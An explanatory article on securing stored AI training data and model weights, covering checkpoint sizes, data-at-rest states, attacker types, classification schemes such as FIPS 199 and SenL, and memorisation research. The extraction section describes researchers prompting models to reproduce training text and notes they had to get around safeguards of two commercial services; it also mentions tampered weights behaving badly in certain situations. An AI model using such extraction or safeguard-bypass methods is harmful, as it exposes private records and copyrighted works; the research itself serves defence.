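# Protecting stored training data and model weights: classification, encryption and leftover data on shared hardware

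## What is stored, in what form, and who might read it

Protecting stored AI data is the branch of information security that covers training data and trained models in storage. A modern AI model is physically a set of files. To make one, a developer gathers a very large body of text, images or other material, called the training corpus, and runs software that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts that material well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough of the right hardware can run the model. That hardware is mostly accelerators, chips such as graphics processors (GPUs), which are so expensive that cloud companies rent them to one customer (or tenant) after another. Developers therefore restrict who can read the files, encrypt them, and try to clear the drives and chips that held them before somebody else uses the same equipment.

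### The inventory

The training corpus exists in at least two versions. The raw version is everything the developer scraped from the web, licensed or bought. The filtered version is what remains after software removes duplicates, spam and anything else the developer does not want the model to learn. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with American, Australian, British and New Zealand partners, recommends documenting any lasting change to an item, such as cropping an image, and storing the result as a new entry, which creates further versions. Fine-tuning sets are smaller collections that a developer uses to adjust a trained model to a task or style of answering. They can be the most private data a developer holds, for example when a hospital supplies its case notes.

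Training then produces its own files. The weight file holds the learned numbers. A checkpoint saves the state of a training run, including the weights and the internal state of the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights. An adapter is a small add-on weight file that changes the behaviour of a larger model. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a discussion of how cloud services run language models, describes a system that uses adapters to let several fine-tuned models share the same GPUs.

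The last item is the KV cache, which holds intermediate results from inference, the running of a finished model. While the model answers, it keeps these results for the conversation so far so that it doesn't have to compute them again. They derive from what users typed, so the cache is the users' data as much as the developer's.

Engineers who serve models to users often call the finished weights a "checkpoint". *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for the weight files plus the small configuration files that a server needs to run them. A saved training state can be seven times as large, so it helps to reserve "checkpoint" for that state and use "weight file" for the finished weights.

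### Where copies come to rest

Suppose a developer trains a language model and offers it to the public. The corpus is kept in a storage system that spreads files over many machines, and the training servers read it in batches. Large training runs are often interrupted. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 54-day period of Meta's Llama 3 training in which 419 of 466 interruptions were unexpected failures of GPUs or servers. Developers save checkpoints so that they lose little work when a failure occurs.

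Each of those checkpoints is a copy of the model and may be stored in several places at once. The system that Han and colleagues built sends small, frequent updates to the main memory of both the training server and a neighbouring server in the same rack. At longer intervals it sends the complete state to remote storage, and it deletes the older copies in memory only once the complete state has safely arrived. Each accelerator saves its own slice, so the checkpoint is a collection of pieces. According to the survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), Meta stores the remote copy in its own distributed file system, and ByteDance uses an open-source one.

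When the run ends, the developer extracts the weights, fine-tunes them (which adds another dataset and more checkpoints) and sends the result to the servers that will answer users. Loading weights from slow remote storage can take more than 60 seconds, according to *PipeBoost* (2025), a paper on starting models quickly. To avoid this delay, serving systems also keep the weights on the server's local drive and in its main memory. Kim and colleagues point out that each server holds its own copy, so a burst of demand that starts the model on many servers creates many copies. Each server also writes a compile cache to disk, a set of programs that the software has generated to run that particular model fast. For a model of seven billion parameters, the cache came to 34 MB. *Tangram* (2025) also leaves the weights of idle models in accelerator memory, so that they are already there when the next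 request for the same model arrives.

Servers can also share the KV cache. Kim and colleagues describe an existing system that places it in a pool of memory that GPUs on several servers read directly. Some copies of the weights leave the data centre. In the talk *Security* (2025), Thiergart, co-lead of a task force on the security of AI laboratories, noted that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops, but expected laboratories to scale this back. Software also leaves copies on drives that nobody asked it to make.

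### How large the files are

The size of a weight file is the number of parameters (individual weights) times the bytes per parameter. *Breaking the Ice* (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026) gives the example of 1.8 billion parameters at two bytes each, which make 3.6 GB. By the same calculation, a model with one trillion parameters takes up 2 TB at two bytes each, the usual precision for training, or 1 TB at one byte each, a coarser format that saves memory.

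A checkpoint is larger because it also holds the values that training uses to update the weights. In mixed-precision training, the accelerators compute with a copy of the weights that uses two bytes per weight, while the optimizer keeps a master copy at four bytes per weight so that very small changes are not lost to rounding. Adam, the most common optimizer, also stores two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient (the direction and amount of the change that would improve the model) and one of the gradient's square.

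| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per parameter | At one trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights used for computation | 2 | 2 TB |
| Master copy of the weights | 4 | 4 TB |
| Running average of the gradient | 4 | 4 TB |
| Running average of its square | 4 | 4 TB |
| Total | 14 | 14 TB |

Han and colleagues arrive at the same 14 bytes per parameter, and *FastPersist* (2024), a paper on faster saving, gives it as a rule of thumb. The 2024 survey reports a 980 GB checkpoint for a model with 70 billion parameters, which also works out to 14 bytes each. Other papers give 16 bytes. That figure goes back to *ZeRO* (2019), and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still follows the same accounting. It measures what a run needs in memory, including two bytes for the current gradient, which doesn't need to be saved because the run recomputes it at every step.

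The figure of 14 bytes per parameter is only a convention. *M+Adam* (2026), which proposes a different optimizer, counts 8 bytes of lasting state per parameter for a version of Adam that stores its running averages at two bytes each, and 7 for one version of its own method. At those sizes, the trillion-parameter model would leave 7 or 8 TB of lasting state. In every case, a developer who wants to resume training must keep the optimizer's part, as *DataStates-LLM* (2026) stresses. Someone who only wants to run the model can discard the optimizer's part and needs just 2 TB of the 14.

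The research organisation RAND (2024) treats the size of model weights as a help in preventing theft, because copying a very large file is easier to notice or block. This help is limited, because even two terabytes, the capacity of the single drive in the test machine described in *PipeBoost*, can be copied over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about four and a half hours.

### Why one stolen file can be worth more than the corpus

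RAND argues that a model's weights are more valuable than its training corpus. To rebuild a leading model, a rival needs the data, the computing power and the accumulated techniques of training. The weight file is the product of all three, so a thief who has it can skip the training. The thief still needs hardware to run the model and must know its architecture, the arrangement of its layers, but may be able to infer that from the structure of the weights.

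Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. RAND puts the reported cost of training at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and the estimated cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). GPT-4's training bill would therefore pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These figures are from 2024 and will have changed since, but hardly by enough to close the gap. Stealing the training data is less necessary, because it often consists of material that the developer scraped from public sites or bought from commercial aggregators, and a rival can collect much of it the same way. Thiergart adds that whoever holds the weights can also remove the safety training that the developer added before release.

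The ranking has exceptions. RAND notes that guarding any particular copy of a model's weights is pointless once the developer has published them. The ranking is also based on value to a thief who wants the model's abilities. A fine-tuning set of medical records may be worth little to such a thief, but its disclosure would harm the patients whose records it contains.

### At rest, in transit and in use

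Security standards distinguish between data at rest, in transit and in use. *SP 800-171r3*, a list of requirements from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for companies that handle sensitive government information, defines data at rest as data that is neither in process nor in transit and that resides on storage devices or in databases. The definition applies regardless of the type of device or how often someone reads from it. Data in transit is moving over a network, and data in use is being processed.

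Loading a model takes its weights through all three states. The weight file begins at rest on a drive. If the drive belongs to a remote storage service, the file is in transit while it crosses the data centre's network to the server. The server reads the file into host memory, the main memory that serves the central processor, then copies it over an internal connection into the accelerator's own memory. The weights are in use once the first computation begins. The file on the drive remains at rest, so the same weights are now in two states, in two places with different protections.

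Model weights can stay readable in host memory after the process that loaded them has ended. Operating systems keep recently read files in a region of spare memory called the page cache, in case a program reads them again. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) shows the effect with a 16 GB model. Fresh processes read its weights at roughly 10 GB per second, whether the file was on a network file system or local storage, because the data was coming from the page cache. Flushing the cache cut the speeds to 34.7 and 130 MB per second.

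An idle copy in main memory is hard to classify. Nothing is computing on it, it is not moving, and it is not on a storage device. NIST's general catalogue of security controls, as reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-28*, refers more loosely to data "located on system components", which arguably include main memory. A developer who encrypts only drives and network links leaves this copy unencrypted.

Accelerators have their own memory, in three layers. Registers are tiny stores inside the computing units that hold the few numbers the chip is working on at that instant. On-chip memory is somewhat larger and slower, and holds data that the units will need again soon. Most of the capacity is in separate memory chips beside the processor. The accelerators that Han and colleagues used had 80 GiB each, so 2 TB of weights would need at least 24 of them. This off-chip memory holds the weights and the KV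 cache. Kim and colleagues explain that vLLM, a widely used program for running models, gives the cache all the space left over from its other needs. After a program ends, its data can stay in any of the three layers until the hardware or software clears it, new data overwrites it or the power goes off.

Encryption is the main defence for data at rest. It scrambles data so that only someone with the key, a string of random values, can unscramble it. Cloudflare's *What is data at rest?* compares this to locking papers in a safe. NSA calls AES-256 the de facto standard. Its 256-bit (32-byte) key can protect a 2 TB weight file, so the problem becomes guarding the key instead of terabytes of data. Storage services usually encrypt the file with one key (the data key) and encrypt that key with another (the wrapping key), which they hold in a separate, better-defended system. In ordinary computing,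 the machine has to decrypt the weights before the chips can work with them, and anyone who can read the decrypted weights doesn't need the key.

### Five possible readers

RAND sorts attackers by their resources, from amateurs to states, and bases its security levels SL1 to SL5 on that scale. For stored data, the reader's access also matters, because an encrypted file can be readable to some people but not others. Five kinds of access cover most cases, and one person can have more than one.

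- A thief of the drive has the hardware and no password. The drive may come from a server, from a laptop or from a batch of discarded equipment.
- An intruder with stolen credentials never touches the hardware. This reader logs in as somebody whom the system trusts, and the system decrypts the files as it would for that person.
- An insider has access for legitimate reasons and abuses it. NSA wants protection against insiders from the moment a developer takes data in. Thiergart's example is an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents on chip design, and the talk proposes that laboratories should treat their own AI models as possible insiders too.
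- The cloud operator owns the machines on which a customer's model is stored and runs. Its administrators can reach the hardware, the software that divides it among customers and, in many arrangements, the keys.
- The next tenant rents the same accelerator or drive afterwards and may find what the previous one left. NIST requires systems to prevent this for shared resources in general, and the rule covers a former user's data even in encrypted form.

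## Classification levels for training data and models

Keeping all five kinds of reader away from every file would be expensive and would slow down the engineers who use the files every day, so a developer has to decide which files matter most. The developer records that decision by giving each file a classification level, a label based on how much harm disclosing the file would do. The level determines how people must handle the file.

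### What the label states

According to lmodel's *SensitivityLevel*, a reference page for a data vocabulary, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 38505-3 defines data sensitivity as the potential harm of unauthorised disclosure. An older US guideline, which IT Law Wiki's *Sensitivity level* quotes, adds the formal approvals that a reader needs and any special handling rules. It also divides the label into a ranked part, in which Secret is above Confidential, and an unranked part, such as a mark for proprietary information. An item can therefore be marked both secret and proprietary.

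A security level, by contrast, rates the defences around an item. RAND's SL1 to SL5, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, are security levels. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes SL5 as a posture that could plausibly thwart top-priority operations by the world's most cyber-capable institutions. If a laboratory kept its most valuable weights on a poorly defended server, they would have a high classification level but a low security level. The Government of Saskatchewan's *Information Protection Classification Guide* also separates the two, with officials classifying an item first and choosing the security measures in an independent step.

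The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that each person's clearance match or exceed the sensitivity of the information they can access. It lists this under the "need-to-know" principle, which limits even cleared employees to the information their jobs require.

A licence sets out what someone who has the file may do with it, such as whether they may sell a product built on it. Anybody can download an openly published model, but its licence may forbid commercial use. A developer keeps its unreleased weights secret, though it may use them however it likes.

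### FIPS 199: three ratings for each kind of information

The US government's scheme for its ordinary systems covers more than disclosure. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually known as FIPS 199, requires agencies to rate each type of information for three separate losses:

- loss of confidentiality, which is unauthorised disclosure
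- loss of integrity, which is unauthorised modification or destruction
- loss of availability, which is disruption of access or use.

Each rating is low, moderate or high, depending on how much the loss could harm the organisation's operations, its assets or individuals. Low means a limited effect, such as minor financial loss or work that is noticeably less effective. Moderate means a serious effect, including significant harm to people short of death or life-threatening injury. High means a severe or catastrophic effect, where the organisation can no longer perform one of its primary functions or suffers major financial loss, or where people may die.

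Confidentiality has a fourth possible value, "not applicable", for information whose disclosure would do no harm. NIST gives the example of public information on an organisation's web server, which it still rates as moderate for integrity and availability because visitors rely on the information being correct and accessible.

Most systems hold several types of information. For each of the three losses, a system takes the highest rating of any type stored on it, a rule called the high-water mark. A system's confidentiality rating must be at least low, and can't be "not applicable", because every system has internal information of its own to protect. NIST also requires password files and key-management information to get protection that matches the most sensitive user data on the system, so a 32-byte key to a weight file needs as much protection as the weights.

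A later standard, NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), or FIPS 200, sets a system's overall impact level at the highest of its three ratings, so a single high rating makes it a high-impact system. It uses the highest rating because the three losses depend on each other. For instance, an intruder who can alter a system's files can often read them too. The agency then starts with the set of security controls for that level and tailors it.

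The high-water mark is a minimum, and managers can rate a system higher. In another of NIST's examples, a power plant's control system holds sensor data, which nobody needs to keep secret, and routine administrative records with low ratings, so the high-water mark for confidentiality is low. The managers raise it to moderate because revealing how the system works could do more damage than revealing the records.

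### Four AI files rated

FIPS 199 binds only federal agencies, but private companies may use it too. A developer that builds a model for hospitals might rate four of its holdings like this:

| Item | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web crawl | Not applicable | Moderate | Low |
| Fine-tuning set of patient notes | Moderate | High | Low |
| Unreleased weights | High | High | Moderate |
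| Openly published weights | Not applicable | High | Low |

The web crawl contains pages that anyone can read. If someone tampered with it, the next model could learn something false or harmful, but the developer filters the data and tests the model before release. If the crawl were lost, the developer could collect most of it again.

Disclosing the patient notes would do serious harm to the patients. The confidentiality rating would rise to high if the notes could put a life in danger, for example by revealing the address of someone hiding from a violent partner. The integrity rating is high because a medical model trained on altered notes could recommend a dangerous dose. The availability rating is low only because the hospital keeps the originals. The hospital would have to rate its own copy higher because doctors use it to treat patients.

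If the unreleased weights were stolen, the developer could lose the advantage it gained from an expensive training run, which fits the "major financial loss" in the definition of high. This rating covers only the value of the weights themselves, not what they might reveal about the notes.

Confidentiality no longer matters for published weights because anyone can download them, but integrity matters more than before. If an attacker replaced the file on the download page with a version that behaves badly in certain situations, every hospital that downloaded it would run the altered model. NIST rates the integrity of its public web page as moderate, but weights used for medical decisions may need a higher rating. The availability rating is low because thousands of users may hold copies.

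Suppose the developer puts the web crawl and the published weights on one server. Neither needs secrecy, so the server's confidentiality is rated low, the minimum. Its integrity is rated high because of the weights, so it is a high-impact system under FIPS 200. Without tailoring, the developer would have to apply strict secrecy measures to files that it wants the public to have. If it added the unreleased weights, the server's confidentiality would also be high, and the crawl would be subject to the same measures. On its own server, the crawl would need only the controls for a moderate-impact system. A server with only the published weights would still be a high-impact system because of their integrity, so the developer would have to use tailoring to remove the unnecessary secrecy measures.

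Ratings also change over time. When a developer releases a model's weights, their confidentiality rating goes from high to not applicable, and the developer can't reverse that later. In its guide to AI cybersecurity risk, the US Department of Defense (DoD, 2025) recommends that system owners also review an AI system's outputs, at least whenever the system is up for reauthorisation. If the outputs contain new types of data, the system may need a different rating.

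### National, defence and company labels

FIPS 199 excludes national-security secrets, which US agencies label Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, in rising order of the damage that disclosure could do. These labels therefore cover only loss of confidentiality, not loss of integrity or availability. A defence model whose weights an enemy had quietly altered could be just as dangerous as a stolen one, but a "Secret" label would not reflect the risk of tampering.

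Much government information, such as a contractor's technical drawings, is neither public nor a national secret. US agencies call it controlled unclassified information (CUI) if a law or government-wide policy requires that it be protected. The CUI Task Force had earlier reviewed the procedures for CUI's predecessor, "sensitive but unclassified" information. CUI is more a set of categories than a level in a hierarchy, because the label depends on which rule protects the information.

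The Department of Defense uses numbered impact levels for cloud services. FIPS 199 also uses the term "impact level", but here the number applies to the service and indicates the most sensitive information it may hold. According to the *SL5 Control Catalog*, a draft list of protections for AI laboratories, level 6 is for providers that work with information classified as secret. An impact level is therefore partly a classification level and partly a security level, because the sensitivity of the data determines what defences the service needs. The UK government's *Government Security Classifications Policy* also links the two by giving every classification a minimum set of controls, each of which builds on the set below.

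Companies usually have their own tiers. Satori's *What Is a Data Classification Framework?*, a software vendor's guide, puts the usual number at three to five. Microsoft's *Data classification & sensitivity label taxonomy* gives an example in which the "Restricted" tier contains health information and bank account data, so the patient notes would belong there. Tier names can also cause problems. Microsoft renamed its "Internal" tier "General" after finding that employees had legitimate reasons to send such documents outside the company.

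Australia offers companies a ready-made classification scheme, which the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *IDCF on a page* describes as voluntary. Its "Data Security Levels" run from 0 to 5+ and classify data rather than defences. The likelihood of an adverse event is part of the label, according to the department's *Data Security Levels*. NIST's FIPS 199 rates only the impact, and agencies consider threats and vulnerabilities separately. A file's Australian level could therefore change when a new group of attackers appears, even though the harm from losing the file would be the same.

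### SenL: a scheme for people, and perhaps for files

The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group behind the SL5 standard, has a scheme designed for AI laboratories, with sensitivity levels from SenL-1 to SenL-5. In the standard, Thiergart and colleagues apply these levels to jobs. A laboratory assigns every job a level based on the position's access to the most capable models and to the systems that protect them. SenL-1 is ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 is for the custodians of the weights.

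The levels form a system of clearances and determine how closely the laboratory vets each holder. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the US government's, and the laboratory also interviews candidates for SenL-4 and SenL-5 and people who know them. It repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. Only SenL-5 holders may enter the most protected rooms without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times.

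The standard has little more than a yes-or-no label for files. "SL5-protected information" consists of secrets and "covered models", meaning models above a capability threshold that the laboratory sets itself. Thiergart and colleagues leave the detailed definitions of the SenL tiers to a separate framework document from November 2025, and accounts of that framework differ. Hacker News user luiscosio, who helped write the framework and appears to be the standard's co-author Luis Cosio, described it as a way to label assets, including weights, training data and evaluation sets, and attach controls to each label. The SL5 Task Force's *PS-3 Personnel Screening*, part of the later web version of the standard, presents SenL as a way to sort personnel by the sensitivity of their access.

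The two accounts are partly compatible, because ranking access by sensitivity requires some ranking of what is being accessed. The published standard, however, does not spell out such a ranking for files. A laboratory that adopts it would know how to vet the engineer who handles the patient notes, but would need another scheme to decide how to label the notes.

### Where one label fits badly

The pages in a filtered corpus may all be public while the choice of pages is a trade secret. FIPS 199 can cover this case because organisations define their own information types. The developer can treat the text of the pages as one type, with confidentiality not applicable, and the selection as another, with a moderate or high confidentiality rating. The filtered corpus reveals both, so it takes the higher rating, while the raw crawl remains unrestricted.

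A developer that wants to keep its data selection secret has to label everything that reveals it, including the corpus, the filtering software and the notes of the meeting where engineers agreed on the selection. RAND makes a more general point in a later report: algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how behind AI progress, are much harder to contain than weights. Weights can be kept in one central place, but insights are spread over code, documentation, communications and people's expertise.

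A collection can also be more sensitive than any single item in it, which is known as sensitivity by compilation. For example, a hospital might remove all names from its patient notes. One note gives a town and an age, another gives the date of an operation, and a third gives an unusual job. Each could describe many people, but a reader who can tell that all three concern the same patient may be able to identify that patient. The Tasmanian Government's *Protecting official information* tells agencies to consider the value of their information "as an aggregate" for this kind of reason.

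The high-water mark can't detect this problem because it takes the highest rating among the parts, so a thousand low ratings still give a low rating. Somebody has to judge the collection as a whole and raise the rating, as the power plant's managers did. This matters for AI because training gathers unusually large amounts of data in one place.

A dataset too large for anyone to inspect in full is the hardest to classify. Suppose a developer has people read 3,000 randomly chosen pages from a crawl of ten billion, and they find nothing sensitive. The developer can then be 95% confident that fewer than about one page in 1,000 is sensitive, which still allows for up to about ten million sensitive pages.

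Software can read more data than people can, but it makes mistakes. *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd* (2025), a study of public archives of scientific papers, tested language models on 300 invented comments like those researchers leave in their files, mixed into real comments from 1,000 papers. Of the invented comments, 200 contained sensitive material, such as quarrels between co-authors or passages from confidential reviews. Many models noticed at least one sensitive element in a comment but missed others. Because such archives are public, a web crawl can pick up this material under the label "not applicable".

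Testing an automatic labeller is also difficult because the test documents may contain the correct label. *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) used American diplomatic cables, which officials had already classified. Some cables stated their classification in the text, so the researchers first had to remove those phrases. Otherwise, a model could have scored well just by finding them.

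Meta's *Privacy-Aware Infrastructure in the AI-Native Era* (2026) describes the same precaution in a working system. Meta has to label millions of items, such as database columns and the inputs to its models, and it hides any existing privacy label from the language model that classifies them. Fixed rules that people have reviewed settle about 85% of cases in milliseconds. The language model handles the remaining 15%, using roughly 400 times as much computation. Meta found that most errors came from weak or missing evidence rather than badly written instructions, and that it helped to show the model where an item came from and who used it. For training data, this suggests that recording each dataset's source and terms when it arrives is better than inspecting billions of pages later.

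Meta also warns against judging such a system by its overall accuracy. If one item in 1,000 is sensitive, software that labels everything "not sensitive" is right 99.9% of the time but finds none of the sensitive items. A developer should instead measure the share of sensitive items that the software finds.

Even with good tools, part of a large dataset will remain unexamined, and the label should make that clear. The Government of Saskatchewan labels information "not classified" by default, until someone decides its level, and uses "public" only for information whose disclosure would injure no one. A developer that uses its lowest level for both would be treating unexamined data as if it had been found safe to disclose.

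### Few levels or many

Schemes with fewer levels are easier to apply. With three levels, an engineer has to remember two boundaries, and the company has to maintain three sets of handling rules. Satori advises a maximum of five main labels with up to five sub-labels each, which allows 25 combinations. People who can't tell neighbouring labels apart will choose inconsistently, so the extra labels won't make the classification more precise.

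Coarse levels lump together things that need different treatment. In FIPS 199, "high" covers both a database whose disclosure could endanger several people and the weights of a model that could help thousands of criminals. NIST's catalogue of controls includes an optional addition to *RA-2 Security Categorization* that has organisations prioritise their systems further to draw finer distinctions. An AI developer with one extremely valuable file and many ordinary ones has good reason to single out that file.

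The choice also determines the consequences of a mistake. When a label is too high, people lose time. Meta gives the example of a field called "age" in a temporary storage system, where it means how long to keep a copy. If the software classifies it as a person's age, it will impose privacy restrictions on the entire pipeline. Labels that are too high can also weaken protection. If a laboratory gave all its training data the top level, hundreds of researchers would need the top clearance, and that clearance would no longer separate the people who handle the weights from everyone else.

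An item labelled too low doesn't get the protection it needs. Pillar Security's *Misclassified or Undocumented Sensitive Data Usage*, a vendor's list of risks, describes a company that fine-tunes a model on sensitive user data that nobody has classified. The data then has no controls, and nobody can check afterwards how the company used it. Labelling too low is usually worse than labelling too high, because a developer can lower a label at any time but can't recall a file that outsiders have copied. When the right level is unclear, it makes sense to start high, provided that someone is assigned to review the label later, because without review items accumulate at the highest levels.

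A classification scheme can record more detail without adding levels. The cables in *A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) carry seven labels, but several only combine a familiar grade with a handling mark, such as "Noforn", which bars foreign readers. VITA's *SEC540 Data Classification Standard*, from Virginia's state IT agency, also has officials identify the type of data and rate its sensitivity in separate steps. At Meta, each classifier answers one narrow question and other systems combine the answers. A developer could do the same with three or four levels of harm and a few separate marks for categories such as medical data, material under licence or data that no one has reviewed. The patient notes would then be "moderate, medical", and an engineer could see how carefully to guard the file and which rules apply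 to it.

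## Whether weights take on the label of their training data

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on the hospital's patient notes, which are labeled "moderate, medical". The resulting weights are a file of numbers that nobody can read as text, but the file still needs its own label. If it inherits the label of the notes, every copy of the model needs the same protection as the notes, including copies in the memory of the servers that run it. If it doesn't, the developer can give the model to people who aren't allowed to see patient files.

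### The argument for inheritance

The argument has four steps:

1. The training data is sensitive.
2. Training leaves some of that data in the weights.
3. Someone who has the weights can get it out again.
4. Whoever holds the weights therefore holds sensitive data, so the weights need the data's label.

The conclusion goes slightly further than the earlier steps support, because the data an attacker can extract from a model may do less harm than the full dataset would. The right label depends on which items can be extracted and how easily. A lower label might be enough if an attacker could recover only a few admission dates from 10,000 notes, but the full label would be right if the attacker could recover the address of someone hiding from a violent partner, even if nothing else could be recovered.

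Researchers distinguish between memorisation and extraction. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) defines memorisation as encoding specific training sequences in the weights, so that the model gives them very high probability. Extraction means getting the model to output such a sequence. A weaker attack, membership inference, only establishes whether a record was in the training set. Kapelinski and Kreutz (2026), in *Not All 4-bit Quantizers Are Equal*, treat extraction as the main threat because it yields the record itself. But if a hospital had trained a model only on the notes of HIV patients, showing that a person's notes were in the training set would reveal their diagnosis.

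### How much a model can hold

Training can't leave more data in the weights than fits there. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured that limit by training small models on strings of random tokens. Random strings have no grammar and no subject, so anything a model knows about them it must have memorised. For N strings of S tokens each, drawn from a vocabulary of V tokens, the dataset contains exactly

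N × S × log₂V bits

of information. The study used 64 tokens and a vocabulary of 2,048, which makes 64 × 11 = 704 bits per string. A model that has memorised a string gives it a high probability p, and with the model's help the string can be written in only −log₂p bits. The saving, added up over all the strings, is the amount the model has memorised. As the researchers added strings, this total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

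At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 GB, in a weight file of 16 GB. The figure is rough, because the models in this experiment had at most 20 million parameters. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method, with random labels and a different family of models, and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter, or 0.8 GB for a model of this size. When Morris and colleagues stored each parameter in four bytes instead of two, the average capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

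Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. With an estimated capacity of 3.6 GB, it has about one bit for every 520 tokens, so it can't contain its corpus. But a private fine-tuning set is far smaller. If the hospital's 10,000 notes take up 4 KB each, they total 40 MB, or about 1% of that capacity, so the capacity limit doesn't protect the patients.

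Capacity also doesn't show how many records are recoverable. A model may use thousands of bits on one passage and none on the next million, and much of its capacity goes to general patterns such as grammar. It may also retain enough about a text to reveal that the text was in the training data, but not enough to reproduce it. In some tests on real text, Morris and colleagues could identify training sequences with a score of 0.97, where guessing scores 0.5, even though the models reproduced none of them.

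The tests on real text are also the best evidence against step 2 for an average record. The researchers removed every duplicate from a web dataset, trained models on larger and larger portions of it, and gave them the start of training sequences to complete. Models trained on very small portions completed every sequence, but with large portions the success rate fell to almost exactly the rate for text the models had never seen. Models can complete some unseen text because it is easy to predict, so the remaining successes were no sign of memorisation.

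### What researchers have extracted

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, looked at individual works instead of averages. They tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. Moving through each book in small steps, they gave the model 50 tokens of text and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. This is the product of the 50 tokens' individual probabilities, so even a model that assigns 90% probability to each correct token has only a 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, chance of producing the whole passage.

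The researchers counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1%. The probability is far lower for text the model has not memorised. For a novel published after the models' training, no passage reached even 10⁻¹³ percent, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations.

The share of a book they could extract varied enormously. The table compares the first Harry Potter novel with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta, at two levels of probability.

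| Model | Book | Extractable at 1% or more | Extractable at 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.26% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages across the whole collection the books came from, but it had memorised nearly all of *1984* and reproduced almost all of *Harry Potter* from its first few words. An average rate is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has memorised a particular record. The result doesn't carry over directly to secrets, because famous books are quoted and copied all over the web, while a patient note usually exists in one place. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative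 AI Models* (2026) identifies duplication as a factor that makes memorisation more likely.

Commercial services try to stop their models from reciting such text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four services in August and September 2025 without access to the weights. They recovered 95.8% of the same *Harry Potter* novel from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For Claude and GPT-4.1, they first had to get around the safeguards. The settings differed between services, so the figures should not be used to rank them. Most of the attempts on eleven in-copyright books recovered 10% or less.

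These safeguards don't apply to someone who has stolen the weight file, so a low rate of training data extraction through the service is a poor reason to give the file a low classification label.

Researchers also disagree somewhat about how to interpret extraction tests. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that reproducing a training text doesn't by itself show that the model memorised it, because the model may have predicted it. The paper proposes running the same test on similar text from outside the training data and counting only results that clearly exceed that level. *Probabilistic "Copies"* cautions that a failed extraction doesn't show that the text is absent. It cites estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences, which is too wide a range to help in choosing a label.

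The experiment closest to the hospital's case comes from Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health System, without removing identifying details, and collected 10,000 responses. The responses contained 3,192 items of protected health information from the records: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. The researchers then read 200 responses that overlapped noticeably with the records and found 128 sensitive items. Of these, 30 were protected information that their detection software had missed. The other 98, such as family traumas and histories of substance use, fell outside the standard definition of protected health information.

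Some of these findings are less alarming than they sound, because an age alone identifies nobody and the researchers' example of a name is that of a doctor signing a report. Medical records also contain a lot of standard phrasing, which could explain some of the matches. Given 500 tokens of a record, the model matched a 30-token stretch of it in 7.24% of cases even before fine-tuning, and in 28.17% afterwards. With only 50 tokens, the rate rose from zero to 2.29%, which is harder to explain by standard phrasing.

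Stopping the training early wouldn't have solved the problem. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a second model on the same records, memorisation had risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, but the model's diagnoses kept getting more accurate until the seventh.

The evidence supports giving weights the label of their training data when a model is trained several times on a small private dataset, but not on the basis of the average page in a huge corpus without duplicates.

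### Keeping the data out of the weights

A developer who wants a lower label for the weights can dispute one of the steps in the argument. Filtering out the sensitive records before training addresses the first step, because the weights then contain nothing derived from those records. This is the most convincing reply when it works, but it depends on finding the records. The software in the Yale study missed items that human readers found, and replacing names still leaves a rare diagnosis or an unusual family history in the text.

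Deduplication makes memorisation less likely and takes little compute, but it misses facts that are repeated in different words. If 50 differently worded notes mention the same patient's overdose, software that looks for identical passages will keep all of them.

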